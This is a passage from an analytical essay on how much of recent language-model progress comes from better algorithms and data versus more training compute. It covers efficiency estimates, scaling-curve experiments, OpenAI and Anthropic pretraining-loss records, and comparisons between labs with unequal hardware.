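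A critic argued that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had used enormous compute to make up for mediocre methods, so almost any later model that matched them would look like a breakthrough. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections remained. Developers tune newer models more closely to the tests, and many of those models reason at length before answering, which reduces training compute but uses more each time they are run. Allowing for such problems, Scher's best guess was twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure was between 2 and 200.

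In the newest measurement, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on various combinations of the published recipe and the best-known public dataset of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Both together improved it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than 12 × 3.7 = 44-fold, so multiplying separately measured gains can exaggerate the total.

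| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet on images | 1.7× |
| Ho's team, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Language model pretraining | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Recent language models | General capability | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Catching up with existing models | 16× to 60× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small models on public data | 1.57× |

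*The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and the experiment has since extended it downwards. In February 2026, Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter was 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including improvements made after pretraining. He warned that his number might change from day to day. The rate may have changed since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

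### Catching up and moving the frontier

Estimates differ partly because people measure different things. Scher measured catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls. Forecasters of human-level AI care more about how far better methods improve the most capable model that a given amount of compute can produce.

Catching up with the leading developer is easier than reaching a capability first. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because analysts usually count only the small model's compute, and not the compute needed to train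 the teacher. Distillation doesn't help a developer get past the teacher.

To measure algorithmic progress at the frontier, one would need to know how well a model trained with 2019 methods on the largest computers of 2026 would perform. Nobody would pay for that training run, so analysts either train old designs at small sizes and extrapolate, or compare existing models and try to adjust for the difference in compute.

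*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. But at the top of the range, the paper attributes 80% to 90% of performance to compute. Compute there had grown about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

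The figure of 5,000 is probably too high. The best early model in the data was Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger model that almost certainly used far more compute. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared. Still, the contrast explains how the compute needed for an old ability can fall sharply while the next ability still takes a much bigger training run.

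Models from the same company also differed greatly in efficiency. After Mertens and colleagues controlled for developer and date, a model near the top of the range got 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom. With that much variation, two or three models can easily determine the slope of a fitted line.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

Ho noticed that his own estimates imply an oddly large improvement from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The models came out almost six years apart, so at a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, the second should have been about a million times as efficient. But the two designs are fairly similar, and it's hard to see which inventions could add up to that much.

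Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain claimed earlier. They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The model was a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and had only 3.6 million parameters.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
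| A newer way of activating artificial neurons (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW in place of SGD) | 1.67× |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |

These gains did not fully multiply either. Combined with the gain from switching to transformers from an older kind of network, they should have made the complete modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the old one, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one part of a well-matched design reduces performance by more than adding that part had improved it, so the test overstates the part's value.

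They then added estimates from other studies for improvements they could not easily test: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of what was missing turned out to depend on the size of the training run. Before 2017 the standard network for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted curves to the part of the loss that training can remove, above a floor of 1.9:

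transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

C is training compute in FLOP. The exponents matter most, because they make the LSTM fall further behind as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's error above the floor but only 14% of the LSTM's. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get the error down to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. Extrapolating to the usual size of training runs in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

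By contrast, the small improvements in the table save about the same fraction of compute whether the training run is large or small. A transformer without the later refinements to its design improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, and so did one with the older optimiser.

### The Chinchilla correction

The other improvement that grew with scale was a change in how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study concluded that developers should increase size and data about equally. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete parameter count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

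The two rules give very different models. Here is what the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use recommend for 10^24 FLOP:

| | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion |
| Chinchilla rule | 41 billion | 4 trillion |

The correction is free and needs no new kind of network, but it counts as algorithmic progress because it lets developers reach the same loss with less compute. The saving grows with the compute budget. At 10^19 FLOP the old and corrected rules perform almost equally well, which helps explain why nobody spotted the mistake in small experiments. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues use, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Their formula gives a factor of about 18 at 10^24 FLOP.

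Extending all the curves to the 2023 budget, they can account for a gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

| Source | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the small refinements | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. By that measure, two changes make up 88% of the progress they reconstructed. A factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained. They suggest that better data, better text splitting, many small inventions or errors in their own curves could explain it.

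If they are right, small developers gained much less than large ones from the same decade of research. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over about ten years, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given through cheaper hardware. Improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is far below other measures of efficiency.

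### Progress relative to what?

When a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. If researchers invented nothing after the transformer and just trained larger ones each year, each new model would beat an LSTM by a wider margin than the last. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report steady algorithmic progress, while someone using the first transformer would report none.

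Gundlach and colleagues calculate efficiency growth for the same series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained on ever more compute, against two baselines. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

This doesn't prove that Ho's 2024 estimate is wrong. His data included models of different sizes from the same year, so in principle it could show whether a later model beats an earlier one trained on equal compute. But the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year throughout the period, so newer models were usually also bigger, and the effects of newness and size are hard to separate in the data.

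### How far the experiments can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. They had to extend their curves by several orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 compute budget, so a small change in slope greatly changes the result. With the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, making the gap between the two exponents up to 25% larger or smaller than measured turns the 3,360-fold gain into anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A less favourable way of fixing the curves widens the range to between 17-fold and two million-fold. The total is therefore only a rough guide, although the same two changes account for most of it in every version.

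The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years finding the best settings for transformers at each size and put very little effort into doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, earlier estimates of the gain from switching to transformers, at 2017 scale, were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold, not far from the 77-fold estimate.

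Gundlach and colleagues' experiments left out several important methods. They took the twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs from other people's work and treated it as constant, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Both found that the gain keeps growing with compute. This undermines Gundlach and colleagues' numbers but supports their main idea, since it moves the largest of their fixed gains into the scale-dependent group.

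Reinforcement learning is a bigger omission, because their study stops in 2023 and measures only pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says the move to reasoning models was as big an improvement as the transformer on some tests, and an early estimate put the gain at tenfold. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with scale. It probably grows, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward its successes. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving early.

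### Better data

The reported tenfold yearly gain could instead come mostly from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which was trained largely on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure old forum posts, but nobody tests for that, so Qwen3 looks far more efficient.

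A better data recipe counts as algorithmic progress, but it matters which part of the method improved. Filtering a fixed collection of web pages will eventually stop producing improvements, while a better network design can be used on any data.

In Patel and Han's experiment, data contributed about three times as much as model recipes, which supports Millidge. But they doubt that this holds for large models. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best text. A large one can absorb nearly everything, and filtering too hard means training it repeatedly on the same text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute. If so, the gain from better filtering shrinks with scale, while the gain from the transformer grows. Patel and Han also think that recipes mattered mainly because they stopped large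 training runs from breaking down, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP could not show.

Data may explain recent progress better than scale does. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so methods that help only with more compute could not have caused most of that improvement.

### How much the tweaks add up to

Byrnes thinks human-level AI would run on a gaming PC. If people quickly get close to the best possible efficiency once they have the right idea, a new kind of AI could become powerful soon after somebody invents it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the history of language models fits this pattern. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or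 about 30% a year.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the same ability became roughly 600 times cheaper in seven years. Byrnes suggests that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

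Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the rate of algorithmic progress at about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and difficulty connecting them cuts the share of their computing power it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. The company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone tracking its hardware has already counted the new chips as if the share had never fallen.

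A commenter replied with published data showing that large training runs used about 30% of their chips' computing power in 2019 and 38% to 55% more recently. That is less than a twofold improvement, and much less than Byrnes had allowed in his first version. The commenter also argued that he had relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested only about six of the field's more than forty inventions. A newer optimiser called Muon gave about a twofold gain by itself. DeepMind's Gopher matched the scores of the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT model families on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute and without distillation.

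In response, Byrnes raised his estimate for the core algorithm from between three- and fivefold to tenfold. Gopher did not persuade him, because it had trained on about twenty times as much text from books. It also came out in 2021 and the other two models in 2023, so the comparison shows that one laboratory had an advantage, not that methods improved over time. A reply on behalf of Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that Muon and many of the other inventions came after their study's 2023 cutoff.

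Counting FLOP misses any invention that makes a model possible without reducing the compute it needs. In the list of forty inventions, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention a training gain of 1, meaning none, although the technique saves a lot of memory and helped make long documents practical.

### What "separate" can mean

Analysts can separate algorithmic progress from compute if they specify an old method, a new method and an amount of compute, because an experiment can then measure the gain. The separation is less reliable when they turn that gain into a yearly rate and multiply it by growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does this, combining hardware that gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, spending that grows 2.5-fold and better algorithms into growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year. That figure is a reasonable description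 of a period in which all three grew together, but a poor guide to what would happen if spending stopped growing, because some of the algorithmic gain would stop too.

Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

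Under the usual assumption, capability is proportional to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while T is larger than A. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing. If T then also rises to 200, capability rises to 40,000, and a statistician might credit the new hardware with a gain that also depended on the earlier improvement in algorithms. Capability can't be divided into a share from each factor, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width.

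Real methods fall somewhere between these cases. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the problem gets much smaller if a company compares its new methods with those it used a few months before, at the scale it is using now. When the reference is an LSTM from 2012, nearly all the growth in compute since then inflates the result, but compute hardly changes over a few months. Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure their progress this way, in which case they have better figures than anyone outside.

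Compute also affects which algorithms people find. A method that works only at scale may look useless in a small trial, so a laboratory without big computers may never discover it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and a laboratory can find that out only by running the larger test. Hanson suggests more generally that better hardware lets people find better software.

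The most useful number for a forecaster would be the yearly gain at frontier scale with compute held fixed. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold comes closest, but they measured it with public methods and training runs about ten million times smaller than the largest ones. Davidson has asked the companies to publish the data needed to calculate the gain at frontier scale.

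## Whether more compute is enough by itself

Compute and methods usually improve together, so it is hard to tell how much progress either would have produced alone. The best evidence comes from cases in which only one improved, or in which rival developers had very different amounts of hardware.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. A base model has finished pretraining but not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in 2026, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. These losses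 correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the unreleased model.

Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is 4 to 10.

Scaling laws would instead lead a forecaster to expect the line to flatten gradually. If compute grows by a steady factor each year, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, and that percentage is a smaller absolute cut once the loss is lower.

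A sudden jump in compute could bend the line downwards, but Raschka notes that he would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, the best available check is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI, said at the time that it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Its loss was 0.876, about 4% below GPT-4's, whereas the curve that OpenAI fitted for GPT-3 would have given a cut of 10.5%. The compute needed to get from 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 depends heavily on which of these rates applies:

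- On the GPT-3 curve, it would take about 19 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, which comes to roughly elevenfold over the period, so 19-fold would be unusual but possible.
- At the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, it would take several thousand times as much, which no company could have managed.

Both calculations are rough. OpenAI fitted the GPT-3 curve to ordinary text instead of code, and GPT-4.5 may have had problems that made extra compute look less useful than it was. Still, compute alone can explain the change only if the more favourable rate holds and OpenAI also scaled up faster than the usual trend.

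### Late research, or a faulty gauge

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. Spud appeared at the bend in METR's chart. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining seems to have followed within five or six months, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months. So OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then done several larger training runs on hardware it already had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes the model as bringing together "years of research" on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

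The overall record fits this explanation quite well. Loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take about 240 times as much compute on the GPT-3 curve. Over roughly four years, that is a three- to fourfold increase each year, close to the usual growth of the largest training runs. On this reading, progress was unusually slow before 2026 and caught up that year. A forecaster who extended the steep 2026 trend into 2027 would then be counting the same delayed research twice.

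Delay and new methods are compatible explanations, since the delayed research presumably consisted of better methods. But they lead to different predictions about whether the present speed will last. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the line should flatten once the backlog is gone, but if the company is now finding methods faster than before, the line should stay steep.

The gauge itself may be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. There are several ways this could happen:

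- OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. The newer one has more possible tokens, so each tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. That would make the models of 2024 and 2025 look worse than they were, and could explain some of the flat stretch. It couldn't explain the steep one unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.
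- Raschka expects that some gains in pretraining will come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model that trains on more code will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily being better at anything else.
- A developer can also change a model's loss by adjusting how it shrinks the training steps near the end of pretraining. The finished model, after reinforcement learning, may be just as good either way.

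Anthropic's record provides a partial check because it comes from another company, with different models and code. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, published the company's losses in reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that only the slopes are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code.

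| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

METR finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years. The size of the speed-up depends a good deal on whether the unreleased model is counted. From June 2024 to April 2026, the loss fell by about 0.016 a year. From April to November 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it fell at a yearly rate of about 0.022 counting only released models, and about 0.043 with the unreleased one included. There is fairly good evidence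 that both companies sped up somewhat, but only OpenAI seems to have sped up sevenfold, which again supports the view that OpenAI had fallen behind its own trend.

### Better scores at the same loss

METR compared the loss record with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score using the method of Ho and colleagues, and with a similar index of its own. Neither index shows a break in early 2026, although both should have bent upwards too if progress consisted only of lowering the loss.

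Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's loss and capability measurements, which three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed on 5 December 2026. They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Loss can't reflect this skill, because OpenAI measures loss on the base model, one token at a time, without letting it reason first, while the capability tests let a model write a lot.

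Suppose a company's models gained 12 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 2 of those points came from better prediction and 10 from better use of their reasoning, while in 2026 the split was 9 and 3. The loss would barely move in the first year and drop sharply in the second, even though the score rose by the same amount. The METR researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

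Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives much better evidence that loss and capability can diverge. He compares models by pretraining loss and by AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

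| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(The Claude losses come from Anthropic's code and the others from OpenAI's.)

The three Sonnet models came out within eight months and predicted text about equally well, but the last scored more than ten points higher in capability than the first. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

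GPT-4.5 and o3 provide something close to a controlled comparison of two ways to improve on GPT-4o. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by enlarging pretraining, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. For o3, OpenAI kept pretraining roughly the same and trained the model to reason, which raised the score by 22 points. More pretraining helped, but in that period a new method helped about twice as much.

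Reinforcement learning could do this because a base model has learned a good deal that it doesn't use. Given a hard mathematics question, it tends to continue with the kind of text that usually follows one, which may be a quick and wrong answer. Rewarding correct answers strengthens habits such as splitting a problem into steps, checking a result, or abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits don't help it predict the next token of somebody else's code, and OpenAI says that reasoning before answering does not lower a model's perplexity.

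The index may somewhat overstate the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can use it most easily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming, and test-makers like those tasks for the same reason. A model that gains 22 points on such tests could improve less at writing a good legal argument or running a company.

The method also uses a great deal of compute. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it about 6, so the total is

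8 × 10^11 × 10^4 × 6.4 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is more than the whole of GPT-3's training. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had used about ten times as much compute on this kind of training as it had for o1. So compute accounts for part of the 6.5 points between o1 and o3, but only because somebody had already found a method that could put the extra compute to use.

AI companies sped up at different times, which also suggests that the method mattered. Epoch AI found that the best public score began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, when reasoning models were about to appear. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. If hardware were the cause, we would expect companies that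 were all buying chips to speed up at about the same time. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale training in reasoning later. Others credit AI systems that help Anthropic's researchers, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Training runs below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan wrote in the same article that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media, saying that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). McCandlish clarified that the 10^26 FLOP figure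 includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

In the same article, though, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because they concern different uses of compute. The figure of 10^26 FLOP is for training one finished model. Research compute covers everything a company does to find out how to train that model: trial runs, failed ideas, generating synthetic text, and building and testing the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

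Suppose a company's chips perform 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take up less than six days of that capacity, so the company could use fifty times as much compute for research and serving customers as for the run itself. If it doubled its hardware and used all of the new chips for experiments, its next model might be much better without any increase in training compute. Someone who looked only at the training run would credit the whole improvement to algorithms, while someone who looked only at the company's purchases might credit it to hardware.

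Synthetic data makes the distinction even less clear. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's compute total may leave out the compute used to generate that text. The same omission makes distilled models look so efficient.

Kaplan's figures cover only "most" Claude models. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Even 10^26 FLOP is a lot of compute, about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Anthropic also had a policy reason to publish the figure, because since June 2026 it has been asking legislators to lower the compute threshold at which safety rules apply from 10^26 to 10^25. That is no reason to think the figure is wrong, but nobody outside the company can check it.

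Kaplan expects the trend to go further. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. If so, forecasters would learn very little from the size of the largest training run and would have to track research compute, which companies rarely disclose.

### Laboratories with unequal hardware

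If compute were enough by itself, AI companies should rank roughly in order of the size of their computers. We can check this against Epoch AI's public scores, which run to December 2025. The scores are uncertain, often by five points or more in either direction, so small differences mean little.

Meta is the clearest case of a company with plenty of hardware and disappointing models. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips of a restricted type. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute, yet its March 2025 version scored 136.5, compared with 127.7 for Llama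 3.1 405B, released eight months earlier.

Meta's next attempt, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 132.7 in April 2025, still below DeepSeek-V3. Maverick was a fairly small training run: with 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion tokens, it took around 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3. Meta had the chips for a much larger model and was training one, Behemoth, but did not release it alongside Maverick. Maverick's score is often taken as proof that Meta wasted its hardware. It does show that a company can own a great deal of compute without producing a leading model, but it is weaker evidence of how a model trained with that much compute would have performed.

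Elon Musk's company xAI is an example on the other side. It started in 2023, years after its main rivals, and built a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips the following year. Its Grok-2 scored 130.4, Grok 3 scored 138.7 in April 2025, and Grok 4 scored 147.4 that July, when the best score from any company was 148.7. Grok 3 only about equalled DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, even though xAI had far more hardware. But xAI came within about a point of the best score in roughly two years, which would have been very hard without the chips. Hardware wasn't its only advantage, since xAI also hired experienced researchers and could read what others had published.

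Comparisons within one company can be much cleaner. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute, but gave Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Gopher scores 104 on Epoch AI's index and Chinchilla scores 111. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but Chinchilla also did clearly better in DeepMind's own tests.

### Chinese laboratories

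US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so comparing the two countries is like running the same experiment on a larger scale. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing performance in its data was in the United States and 15% was in China, roughly a fivefold gap. The gap in capability has been modest. The table lists strong Chinese models from Epoch AI's data, each with the first model from a US company that scored at least as high.

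| Chinese model | Score | First US match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, November 2023 | 117.5 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 20 months |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |

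These delays show the gap at its shortest, because each was measured on the day a Chinese company released a good model. At the end of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3's score from April, so the delay had grown to more than eight months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was by then almost nine points ahead of the best Chinese model. Chinese developers were still some months behind in late 2026.

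A fivefold disadvantage in compute leads to a delay of only a few months, which is about what the compute view predicts. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good methods and a fifth of the hardware would reach each level about 0.7 years, or eight months, after the leader. The agreement with the delay at the end of 2025 is partly luck, since a country's stock of chips is a poor guide to its largest training run. Still, a developer with far fewer resources can be only a short time behind in a fast-moving field, so the short delay doesn't show that compute hardly matters.

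The assumption of equally good methods is plausible largely because methods spread more easily than chips. American laboratories published the transformer and the Chinchilla results, and anyone could use them. DeepSeek also published much about its methods, which its American rivals could use. A follower also saves research compute because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. But some improvements help more at larger scale, so a developer with less compute gains less from copying them.

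Followers can also train on the outputs of stronger models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If it did, some of the compute behind DeepSeek's results was OpenAI's, and the comparison exaggerates what a laboratory could do with so little hardware and no stronger model to train on. The hardware figures may also be too low, because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. All of these complications make Chinese laboratories look more efficient than they would be on their own. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a developer could reach human-level AI first with a fifth of the leader's compute, but much better evidence that it could follow soon afterwards.

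### Three claims about compute

People who say that compute is enough may mean quite different things. The strongest claim is that a developer could reach human-level AI by running present or older methods on bigger computers. Nobody has refuted it, since nobody has trained a model of 2020 design on a million times GPT-3's compute, and the power law doesn't show where such a model would stop improving. But the amount of compute required looks very large. Meta's model families show how much extra compute helps when the methods stay nearly the same. The Llama 2 models all trained on the same amount of text, and going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion, with ten times the compute, raised the score from 94 to 114. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion took about 50 times the compute and raised the score by only 12 points. The last step, from 70 billion to 405 billion,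 added fewer than 3 points for almost six times the compute.

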